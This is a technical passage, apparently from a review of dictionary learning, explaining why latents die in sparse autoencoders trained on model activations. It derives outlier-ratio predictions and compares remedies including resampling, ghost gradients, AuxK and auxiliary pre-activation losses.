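Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and let the loss be half its squared length. For latent $i$, with encoder vector $w_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, the gradients on one input are

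$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -a_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -h_i\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it isn't. For an inactive latent, the decoder gradient is zero because the coefficient $a_i$ is zero, just as in classical sparse coding. The encoder gradient is zero because a small change to $w_i$ would leave the latent's output at zero, and so wouldn't change the reconstruction.

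The factor $d_i \cdot e$ measures how well the latent's decoder vector matches the error, but it is multiplied by $h_i$, which is zero for an inactive latent. An inactive latent therefore gets no update, even if its decoder vector points exactly along the error. An L1 penalty doesn't help, since its gradient is also multiplied by $h_i$.

A latent is normally inactive on most inputs and learns from the rest. If it is inactive on every input, its encoder vector, decoder vector and bias get no gradient. It can still become active again, because its pre-activation also depends on the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which keeps learning as long as some latents are active. With TopK, the level it has to reach also depends on the other latents, so a change in that level can revive it too. Chaudhry and colleagues' description of such latents as permanently inactive is therefore slightly too strong.

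Simon and colleagues call a latent that is inactive on every input dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is always negative, so that ReLU sets it to zero, and dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is positive on some inputs but never among the $k$ largest. TopK autoencoders usually apply ReLU as well, so they can lose latents in both ways.

### The outlier ratio

In the layers where many latents died, Simon and colleagues found dimensions whose values were large and nearly the same on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose encoder weight on the large dimension is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. An encoder vector of length 1 typically picks up about ±1 from all the other dimensions together. The first latent is therefore active on every input, and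 the second is never active.

The same split works for any set of activations. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation is

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varying}}$$

The constant part depends on how well the latent's encoder vector aligns with the mean, and only the varying part responds to the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size with the outlier ratio,

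$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is here the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. It doesn't matter whether one dimension or many make the mean large, because only the length of $\mu$ enters the ratio.

The encoder vectors start as random directions, so in $d$ dimensions the constant parts follow a roughly normal distribution across latents, with a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. For a typical latent, the varying part has a standard deviation across inputs of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. For example, with 100 dimensions, a mean of length 30 and a $\sigma$ of length 10, $\gamma$ is 3, and the standard deviation is 3 for the constant parts and about 1 for the varying parts.

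Among 100,000 inputs, the largest varying part of a latent's pre-activation is about 4.26. If the constant part is −5, none of these inputs makes the pre-activation positive. About 8% of latents have a constant part below −4.26 and are dead-by-ReLU.

Being selected is much harder. Suppose TopK keeps 64 of 8,192 latents. If the constant parts dominate, roughly the same 64 latents have the largest pre-activations on every input, and the lowest of these has a constant part of about 7.25. Even on its best input, another latent's pre-activation exceeds its constant part by at most 4.26, so it needs a constant part of about 3 to be selected even once. About 84% of latents have a smaller constant part than that.

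For $W$ inputs and $N$ latents, the general formulas are

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{W}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $u$. The number of dimensions cancels out. With 100,000 inputs, $k$ = 64 and $N$ = 8,192, $C$ is 4.26 and $t_k$ is 2.42.

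| $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 | Positive on some input but never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 76% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | 67% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% | 55% |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% | 49.2% |

The third column includes the latents in the second. In the limit of a large outlier ratio, a latent is always negative if its constant part is negative, which is true for half of all random directions because they point away from the mean. Only the 64 latents best aligned with the mean are ever selected, and they are active on every input, so a large ratio creates overused latents as well as dead ones.

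The share of latents that are always negative again depends on the counting window. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million inputs, which raises $C$ to 5.2. This halves the share to about 4% at $\gamma$ = 3, but only lowers it from 30% to 26% at $\gamma$ = 8.

### How well the formulas predict deaths

Simon and colleagues measured the outlier ratio $\gamma$ and the death rates of untrained autoencoders for 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be. A rank correlation also shows only that $\gamma$ puts the death rates in roughly the right order, and gives little information about the percentages themselves.

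The experiments on artificial data are better evidence of cause. Simon and colleagues added a constant to one dimension and changed nothing else. Larger constants killed more latents, and the ReLU deaths closely followed the formula. The TopK formula became accurate above a ratio of about 3, which makes sense because it assumes the same latents win on every input. Keeping the mean fixed and changing the spread gave the same curves.

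In real activations, tokens can differ greatly in the size of their activation vectors. This inflates the standard deviations and lowers the ratio $\gamma$, but multiplying a token's vector by a constant doesn't change which latents rank highest on it. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale each token before computing $\gamma$, though they train the autoencoders on the original activations. On DINOv3-7B, a vision model, rescaling multiplied $\gamma$ by up to 16.9. Without rescaling, the correlation between $\gamma$ and deaths in that model was negative (−0.61), so a researcher relying on the raw ratio would have picked out the wrong layers.

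The ReLU formula also predicts too many deaths when activations have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest varying part among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, while the formula uses 4.26. A latent with a constant part of −6 standard deviations is dead according to the formula, but a few unusual inputs in that layer can still activate it. Replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the predicted rate at $\gamma$ = 8 from 30% to 16%. The measured errors were mostly smaller, with dead-by-ReLU rates 5 to 15% below the prediction in the affected layers of ESM3 and a related protein model.

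Low-rank activations, which vary in only a few directions, cause errors the other way, because they add TopK deaths that $\gamma$ can't predict.

### Why some deaths reverse and others last

A latent that is dead at the start of training can recover. Simon and colleagues tracked dead latents on artificial data with $\gamma$ = 20, training for 2 million steps of 4,096 inputs each. The dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps. The number of dead-by-ReLU latents declined much more slowly and hadn't reached zero by the end.

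Dead latents in TopK autoencoders revive because the set of selected latents changes during training. At first, the latents best aligned with the mean are active on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean. Because their decoder vectors have length 1, they need large activations to reconstruct a long mean vector, and these raise the activation needed to enter the top $k$. Once they have captured the mean, their activations shrink and this threshold falls sharply. Latents that were previously too weak then enter the top $k$, receive a gradient and start learning.

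A lower level doesn't help a latent whose pre-activation is always negative. Such a latent can revive only as the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ approaches the mean, which reduces the constant part of its pre-activation from $w_i \cdot \mu$ to $w_i \cdot (\mu - b_{\text{dec}})$. Simon and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the bias. The dead-by-TopK latents still revived on almost the same schedule, but the dead-by-ReLU latents stayed dead throughout.

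The bias moves toward the mean slowly, especially when the outlier ratio is high. With ratios up to 5, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. With a ratio of 20, it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps. With ratios of 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70% by then, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead at the end of the runs.

The bias learns the mean slowly partly because it is only added, whereas an encoder weight multiplies the input. If a dimension is always near 1,000, changing a weight by 0.001 shifts the pre-activation by about 1, so the live latents can adapt to the mean with tiny changes. The bias has to move all the way to the mean. The live latents also rebuild the mean first, which leaves little error to push the bias in a consistent direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean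 in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

Recovery time therefore depends on the actual length of the mean as well as on the ratio. One layer of ESM3 and the AlphaFold3 layer both have a ratio of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start in both, as the formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 for ESM3. After the same amount of training, ESM3's dead share had fallen to 83% and AlphaFold3's was still 98%. (The 72% given earlier for AlphaFold3 comes from training with auxiliary losses.)

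By a rough calculation, AlphaFold3's bias is unlikely to reach the mean activation in 100,000 training steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, 100,000 steps can move each entry of the bias by about 100. AlphaFold3's mean has 384 entries, and even if they were all the same size, each would be about 4,000.

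The recovery of dead-by-TopK latents also kills others. As the activations of the winning latents shrink, some of these latents end up with pre-activations below zero on every input. They become dead-by-ReLU and cannot recover until the bias changes. In the artificial data with a ratio of 14, TopK deaths fell by 52 percentage points during the collapse, while ReLU deaths rose by 15. At a ratio of 30, TopK deaths fell by 32 points and ReLU deaths rose by 31. The total barely changed, so tracking it alone would have hidden that about a third of the latents went from one kind of death to the other.

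The same thing happened on real activations. In a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, TopK deaths fell by 79 percentage points and ReLU deaths rose by 76. In that layer, in AlphaFold3, and in a layer of ESM3, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps. Subtracting a large mean before training therefore works better than relying on a long training run to correct for it.

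### Deaths that begin during training

Outliers can't explain every dead latent. Gao and colleagues initialized the shared bias to the geometric median of the activations, an average that extreme values barely affect, so this removed most of the constant part from the start. Even so, in a GPT-2 autoencoder with 2 million latents and $k$ = 32, the share of dead latents reached the 90% mentioned earlier. If all the latents had started with an equal chance of being active, each would have been active about 150 times in 10 million tokens, so most of these deaths probably came from training.

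A high learning rate may be one cause of dead latents. A single large update can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input, and after that the latent has no gradient to bring it back. Gao and colleagues noticed, without testing it systematically, that fewer latents died when they lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. Simon and colleagues write that a high learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without centring, but the caption of the plot they cite gives less than 6% dead at every learning rate once the mean is subtracted. A low learning rate can also lead to dead neurons. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in which all neurons were active at first and TopK competition began later. If the learning rate was too low, some neurons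 hadn't moved close enough to the data before the competition began, and they died when it did.

The evidence that sparsity penalties kill latents is clearer. An L1 penalty lowers a latent's pre-activation on every input that activates it, and a useful latent survives because the reconstruction loss raises it again. If the penalty outweighs the reconstruction loss on every input, the latent stops activating, receives no gradient from either term, and stays silent. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the mean already removed, so no latents were dead at the start. With the strongest penalty, about 80% died during training. Chaudhry and colleagues also blame the L1 penalty, but in their account the problem arises from strongly correlated atoms.

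Simon and colleagues add that lowering $k$ during training can kill latents in the same way. *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, by contrast, recommends lowering $k$ gradually to keep units alive. Both can be right, because each reduction lets fewer latents be active at once, and those that haven't become useful by then are likely to stop being selected.

Some latents may be surplus. Zhang and Wang point out that if a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the extra ones must stay unused or duplicate others. This could contribute to the high death rates in very large dictionaries, but the explanation is hard to test because nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains.

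The Adam optimiser can also kill latents. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and sets the size of each step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. In the standard settings, which Gao and colleagues use, the first average fades within a few dozen steps, while the second takes thousands. Bricken, Davies and colleagues call the resulting problem stale momentum.

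When a latent has been silent for a long time, both of Adam's running averages for its weights are close to zero. If it then fires once and gets a gradient $g$, the average of gradients becomes $0.1g$ and the average of squares becomes $0.001g^2$, whose square root is about $0.032g$. The step is therefore about 3.2 times the learning rate, whereas a steady stream of equal gradients gives steps equal to the learning rate. If the latent then falls silent again, Adam keeps moving its weights in the same direction while the average of gradients fades. In total, this one gradient moves the weights by about 32 times the learning rate, which can easily carry the latent past the point where any input activates it.

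Bricken, Davies and colleagues saw this effect when they trained on small photographs. Once TopK competition was fully in force, Adam and a related optimiser, RMSProp, kept killing neurons for the rest of training, while gradient descent killed none, with or without momentum. The team attributes the deaths mostly to the oversized steps after a silence and less to the continued movement during it. Their comparison supports this, because RMSProp killed many neurons even though it doesn't move silent ones, while gradient descent with momentum does move them and killed none.

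Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a sparse autoencoder with a million latents, trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They combined starting directions suited to low-rank activations with SparseAdam, an optimiser that leaves a weight and both its running averages unchanged whenever the weight's gradient is zero. With the new starting directions alone, many latents still died at that size, so the optimiser probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

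### How this differs from classical starvation

Dead latents and starved atoms both lack updates because they are not selected, but the causes differ. In the sparse coding examples, a feedback loop turned a few early wins into a large gap in selection. In sparse autoencoders with an outlier ratio of 8, about 97% of latents already have no chance of selection before the first update, so the feedback loop is not the cause. Competitive learning is a closer precedent, since its units could also start too far from every input to win.

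Atoms are less likely to die this way in matching pursuit, partly because it can use negative match scores. Suppose we add 10 to the second entry of both inputs in the earlier two-atom example, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Atom 2, at −60 degrees, then scores −8.2 and −9.5, while atom 1 scores 7.8 on both. An autoencoder with ReLU would never activate atom 2. Matching pursuit that selects atoms by the absolute value of their score, as Perrinet uses it for natural images, would select atom 2 for both inputs and give it a negative coefficient.

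The subtraction step in matching pursuit also helps keep atoms in use. Once the first few atoms have removed the mean of the inputs, the rest are selected mostly by how well they match what varies between inputs, whereas in an autoencoder the mean affects every comparison between latents.

Perrinet's gain could revive a latent whose pre-activations are positive but too small for TopK to select, but not one that ReLU always zeroes, since multiplying a negative pre-activation by a positive gain leaves it negative. Adaptive thresholds like Földiák's could help both.

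## Replacing dead units and giving them a gradient

Ordinary training rarely revives a dead unit, so researchers have added steps that do. The older approach overwrites the unit, usually with a copy of an input that the dictionary represents badly. The newer approach keeps the unit's weights and adds a loss term that gives the unit a gradient while it is inactive.

### Replacing atoms with training examples

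Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein built atom replacement into K-SVD, a dictionary-learning method they published in 2006. K-SVD first codes all the training examples, then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it collects the examples that use the atom and subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them. It then uses the singular value decomposition, which gives the method its name, to find the one direction, with one coefficient per example, that best fits the remainder. An atom that no example uses can't be updated this way, because it has no remainder to fit.

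K-SVD therefore replaces an atom that too few examples use with the training example that the dictionary currently represents worst, rescaled to length 1. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein justified this on the assumption that all atoms matter equally, which also underlies Perrinet's homeostasis. K-SVD also replaces one of any two nearly parallel atoms this way, which deals with duplicates like those in Schnass's experiments.

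In the two-atom example, replacement reduces the error to zero in one round. Atom 1, at 45 degrees, leaves a residual energy of 0.5 on each input, so either can serve as the worst-represented example. If atom 2 becomes a copy of the input at 0 degrees, it wins that input with a score of 1 against atom 1's 0.707. Atom 1 then wins only the other input, and the K-SVD update moves it directly to 90 degrees. Perrinet's gain, by contrast, turned atom 2 by about a quarter of a degree per win.

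The online dictionary learning method of Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro (2009) processes examples in small batches and keeps running totals instead of revisiting old examples. To update an atom, it divides by the running total of that atom's squared coefficients. If no example has used the atom, this total is zero and the update is undefined. Mairal and his co-authors replaced such atoms with training examples, which they described as common practice and sufficient in most cases.

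Replacing a dead atom with the worst-represented example can fail, because that example may be a corrupted patch or an outlier, and the new atom may match nothing else. In a small dictionary, the next round can replace the atom again. But a sparse autoencoder may have a million dead latents to replace at once, and they can't all copy the same input.

### Neuron resampling

Bricken and colleagues adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders in October 2023 and called it neuron resampling. They chose the new directions at random from the inputs, favouring those the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They resampled neurons at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000.

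1. Find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder vector.
5. Point the latent's encoder vector in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
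6. Reset the Adam optimiser's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 3, squaring the losses makes their chances of selection 7%, 29% and 64%. This concentrates the new latents on the inputs with the highest loss without giving them all to one. The window in step 1 is half the gap between two checks, so a new latent has 12,500 steps to settle before the window opens.

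The short encoder vector makes the new latent respond only weakly, even to the input it came from, which limits how much it disturbs the latents that already work. This suits a ReLU autoencoder, where any positive pre-activation makes a latent active. Under TopK, a latent with a fifth of the usual response would probably miss the top k and stay dead.

Replacing the whole encoder vector also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 found that latents in the ultralow-density cluster, which fire extremely rarely, have nearly all their encoder weight on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the autoencoder subtracts its shared bias, those neurons contribute an almost constant value, so the weights on them act as a second negative bias, which would remain if only the explicit bias term were set to zero.

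Resampling dead latents gave better results than leaving them alone or giving them fresh random weights. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when Bricken and colleagues resampled too often. Some disturbance is hard to avoid, since thousands of latents can start firing in the same step on inputs that the live latents already partly reconstruct.

The optimiser probably adds to it. Zeroing Adam's averages removes leftover momentum but does not prevent the oversized steps described in the previous section, because a long-inactive latent's averages are already close to zero. Adam normally corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction depends on a step count that usual implementations keep for a whole weight matrix, so by step 25,000 it has almost no effect. If a new latent then gets the same gradient at every step, its steps peak at about 6.6 times the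 learning rate after a dozen steps and are still about 1.3 times after 1,000.

One replication found by experiment a remedy that fits this arithmetic well. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a post on training autoencoders for one-layer language models, cuts the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raises it back over 1,000 steps. With 131,000 latents, using this warm-up both after resampling and at the start of training noticeably improved how much of the language model's performance the reconstructions preserved. The post ranks resampling itself as more important than the warm-up.

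A resampled latent can also die again if the L1 penalty shuts it off before it becomes useful. Anthropic's February update calls it "a constant struggle" that the penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reports that more than half of the latents in very large autoencoders could easily be dead even with resampling. Large autoencoders trained with the 2023 method also often had many nearly identical latents, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024. Anthropic doesn't give a cause, but seeding many latents from similar hard inputs would produce such copies.

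### Ghost gradients

Anthropic's January update introduced ghost gradients as a replacement for resampling that revives dead latents gradually. The method treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens. It then runs the autoencoder a second time using only the dead latents and trains them to predict the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the live latents.

In this second run, each dead latent's activation is the exponential of its pre-activation $v_i$. ReLU would output zero and block the gradient, but the exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere. The combined output of the set $D$ of dead latents is

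$$\hat{e} = \beta \sum_{i \in D} \exp(v_i)\, d_i$$

where $\beta$ scales the output to half the length of the residual. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{ghost}} = c\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

where $c$ makes this loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats $\beta$ and $c$ as constants when it computes gradients.

The target leaves out the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ because the live reconstruction already includes it. *A note on ghost grads* found that several independent implementations added the bias to the dead latents' output by mistake, so those latents had to cancel the bias before they could predict anything.

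The gradient on a dead latent's pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial v_i} = -2c\,\beta \exp(v_i)\; d_i \cdot (e - \hat{e})$$

If a single dead latent's decoder vector points exactly along the residual $e$, its scaled output is half of $e$, leaving the other half as error. The gradient is then $-\tfrac{1}{2} c \lVert e \rVert^2$, so the update raises the pre-activation. The size of the gradient doesn't depend on $v_i$, because $\beta$ grows as the exponential shrinks. A latent with a pre-activation of −20 therefore gets as strong a push as one at −2.

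That changes when many latents are dead and share one $\beta$. A latent at −1 then has an exponential about 55 times as large as a latent at −5, so it gets most of the signal.

The push also depends on direction: by the same calculation, it is downwards if the lone latent's decoder vector is more than 60 degrees from the residual. Meanwhile, the loss turns the decoder vector towards the residual, so the latent can first become useful and then active. Resampling makes it useful and active in one step by copying an input.

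Anthropic found that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and that the autoencoders did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation. If resampling leaves half the latents dead, the two methods are about equally efficient, because an autoencoder half the size trained with ghost gradients uses about the same computation and, if all its latents are alive, has as many working latents.

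### What later tests of ghost gradients found

Within weeks, the February update reported a bug in the original code that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic also found that ghost gradients helped a great deal on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones, and wrote that it did not understand well when or why they worked.

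*Progress Update #1* (2024), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, offers an explanation for the helpful bug. In the original loss, each dead latent receives a larger update when fewer latents are dead. If only one latent in a wide autoencoder is dead, its update is orders of magnitude larger than if many are. Marking every latent as dead shrinks these updates.

To fix this, the team multiplied the loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, so that with 10% dead the factor is 0.1. This consistently improved the results, and applying the loss to all latents at the start no longer helped. The constant $c$ was almost unnecessary.

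Even so, ghost gradients showed no clear advantage over resampling. The team compared how well autoencoders with equally sparse codes preserved the language model's predictions. The original version of ghost gradients did better than no remedy but usually worse than resampling. The rescaled version roughly matched resampling on language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Resampling did relatively better on the activations of individual neurons, and ghost gradients did relatively better on the output of the whole layer. This surprised the team because the layer's output is a simple linear transformation of the neuron activations. The team kept resampling as its default.

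Ghost gradients also occasionally made training diverge. A latent that counts as dead may only be rarely selected. With a selection frequency of 10⁻⁶, a latent has about a 14% chance of not firing for 2 million tokens. When it does fire, its pre-activation can be large, and the exponential of a pre-activation of 10 is about 22,000. The team solved this by capping the exponential at 1 for positive pre-activations, which leaves the gradient unchanged for latents that are truly dead.

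Anthropic estimated the extra computation at 50% per update, because only the decoder has to run twice, but saw total training time rise by about 25% or less.

Reports of success from this period need some care, because other changes to training can also lower the number of dead latents. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), ghost gradients at first seemed to remove the need for three rounds of resampling and the wait for the loss to settle after each. According to a later correction, the implementation had a bug, which was hidden by a reduction in dictionary size at about the same time.

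Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 reported that bug fixes and other training changes had superseded several of the company's earlier interventions, and the original post on ghost gradients now refers readers to this reversal. The April update dropped both ghost gradients and resampling. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, counting a latent as dead if it had not activated over 10 million samples, and neither method lowered the loss further.

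Anthropic had used the new setup with dictionaries of up to a few million latents. The following month, Templeton and colleagues reported the far higher death rates on Claude 3 Sonnet given in the previous section. The two reports do not contradict each other, because Claude 3 Sonnet was a much larger model, but dead latents were clearly still a problem.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the central idea of ghost gradients, training dead latents on the residual, and simplified the rest. Their AuxK loss uses only the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations on each token. If $S$ is this set and $a_i$ is the ordinary activation of latent $i$, the total loss is

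$$L = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$$

There is no exponential and no rescaling of the output. The main settings are:

- **Dead-latent window:** 10 million tokens without firing.
- **$k_{\text{aux}}$:** a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector, such as 512 for GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries.
- **$\alpha$:** 1/32.

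Training was not very sensitive to the last two. Gao and colleagues divided the auxiliary error by a separate scale for each token, because the residual shrinks during training. In the largest runs the auxiliary loss rarely became undefined, and when it did, they set it to zero to avoid ruining the run.

AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute, since it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed. It also limits how many dead latents share the training signal from each token. In an autoencoder with 2 million latents, 90% of them dead, ghost gradients would train about 1.8 million latents on every token, while AuxK trains at most 512. Different tokens select different latents, so a batch of 131,072 tokens can still train many of the dead ones.

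The second part of the remedy is to initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose. Gao and colleagues set each latent's encoder vector (a row of the encoder matrix) parallel to its decoder vector (a column of the decoder matrix), then let the two change separately. Anthropic independently adopted the same initialization in its April update.

This could help because a gradient step moves an active latent's encoder vector towards the input if $d_i \cdot e$ is positive and away from it if $d_i \cdot e$ is negative. Early in training the reconstruction is poor, so $e$ points roughly along the input. If the encoder and decoder start with independent random directions, a latent's decoder vector points away from about half of the inputs that activate it, and updates on those inputs reduce its activation. If they start as transposes of each other, an active latent's decoder vector points towards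 the input, so the first updates tend to increase its activation.

Gao and colleagues tested both measures on GPT-2 with 2 million latents and $k$ = 32. Without either measure, the share of dead latents reached 90%. With one or both, dead latents became common early in training and then generally declined, and using both produced most of the reduction. In a separate test with about 130,000 latents, the transposed initialization also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

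Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, which used both measures, ended with 7% of its latents dead, or more than a million. The 90% and 7% figures come from different language models and dictionaries of different sizes, so the drop between them is not a single controlled result. Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train this autoencoder to convergence. Longer training might have lowered the share of dead latents, since AuxK removed almost all of them by the end of their other runs.

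In the same study, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 for comparison and resampled their dead latents four times. These autoencoders generally had few dead latents, no more than the TopK autoencoders with AuxK. AuxK's advantage is therefore mainly that it suits TopK, works continuously and causes no sudden jumps.

### Latents that AuxK cannot reach

AuxK applies ReLU to pre-activations before it computes $\hat{e}$. If a dead latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the latent contributes nothing to the auxiliary reconstruction and gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss. AuxK can therefore directly train a dead latent only if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but too small for TopK to select. Ghost gradients have faults, but they do reach latents whose pre-activations are always negative.

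The difference matters little for most language models, whose activations have small outlier ratios. In their 2026 tests, Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tried. On several protein and vision models, most latents died even under the best settings. AuxK helped with some of these models, but at least 75% of latents remained dead in the worst cases.

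On artificial data with $\gamma$ = 20, latents that had lost the TopK competition revived about as quickly without AuxK as with it, even though these are the latents it trains. AuxK mainly helped by preventing the new deaths that follow when the winning latents' activations shrink. It gives latents close to zero a gradient that helps keep them above zero.

How much this helps depends on when the latents die. At outlier ratios of 10 to 20, many of the lasting deaths happen during this reshuffling, and preventing them can allow full recovery instead of permanent loss. At ratios of 30 or more, most of the latents that ReLU silences were already dead at the start. They need the shared bias to learn the mean, and AuxK doesn't noticeably speed that up.

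In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, where the ratio was about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK. With AuxK, the share still levelled off at about 25%. Subtracting the mean before training kept the share of dead latents near zero.

One of the team's results fits this account less well. On artificial data with $\gamma$ = 40, AuxK took about 800,000 steps to bring the number of dead latents almost as low as subtracting the mean did. Simon and colleagues attribute this to AuxK speeding up the fall in the activation needed to enter the top $k$. But a lower threshold cannot revive a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, and by the formula in the previous section, about 46% of latents should start in that state at this ratio. Either training changed the bias more in this run than in the others, or AuxK has some further indirect effect.

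The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes a simpler auxiliary loss that can reach these latents by directly rewarding higher pre-activations. The method averages the pre-activations of the latents that did not fire in the current batch and subtracts a small multiple of this average from the loss. The gradient is the same whether a pre-activation is positive or negative.

For latent $i$, this term moves the encoder vector in the direction of

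$$\langle x \rangle - b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\langle x \rangle$ is the mean input in the batch. This is the part of the mean that the shared bias hasn't yet learned. A latent that outliers have silenced has an encoder vector pointing away from the mean, so the term turns it in the direction it needs. But it ignores the reconstruction error, and latents that all turn towards the mean may end up firing on everything. The Kempner Institute accordingly recommends a multiple of only 0.0001 to 0.001, and warns users to check that they haven't simply exchanged dead latents for dense noise.

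A single batch is also a very short window, so a healthy latent that rarely fires gets the push in most batches. This may be useful early in training, when many latents need it, but later it mostly blurs latents that should fire rarely. The Kempner Institute suggests reducing the multiple to zero once dictionary use has stabilised.

Anthropic later stopped using a window. In its January 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, it described a pre-act loss, a small penalty on latents that do not fire, which it found extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. The penalty applies on every input where a latent is inactive, so it has to be far weaker than the other terms. A latent that fires once in 10,000 inputs is pushed toward firing 9,999 times for each time it fires. Földiák's thresholds also get many small adjustments while a unit is inactive for each time it fires.

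### Dead latents on artificial data

Auxiliary losses can also leave latents dead when outliers are not the cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with AuxK on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial activations have only a small constant offset. They set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 384, half the length of the activation vectors, and scaled the loss down in proportion when fewer than 384 latents were dead. Dead latents still became more common when they lowered the average number of active latents to 15.

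Surplus capacity cannot explain these dead latents. The data contain 16,384 true features and the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, so each latent could have represented a different feature.

The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the input several times, here with the first 128 latents, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. This design encourages the early latents to learn common, general features. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the residual of the complete autoencoder. But a dead latent among the first 128 is needed to reduce the much larger residual that those 128 leave by themselves. The later latents remove most of that residual, so little of it remains for AuxK to train on.

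Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group its own auxiliary loss. Dead latents among the first 128 are trained on the reconstruction error left by the first 128 latents, those from 129 to 512 on the error left by the first 512, and so on. This produced fewer dead latents and better matches to the true features, especially when few latents were active per input, but some latents still died.

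Autoencoders that used matching pursuit as their encoder had no dead latents at any setting and needed no auxiliary loss. They also reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. The number of dead latents can therefore be a misleading measure of quality, because keeping every unit in use does not ensure that the units learn the right features.

### What revival leaves uneven

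Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK act on a latent only when its firing falls below a threshold, and they stop as soon as it fires again. A homeostatic rule corrects every unit in proportion to its distance from the target frequency, whether it fires too often or too rarely. The difference is large in practice because the threshold is far below the average firing frequency. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 2 million latents, AuxK does not act on a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, although this is about 150 times less often than average.

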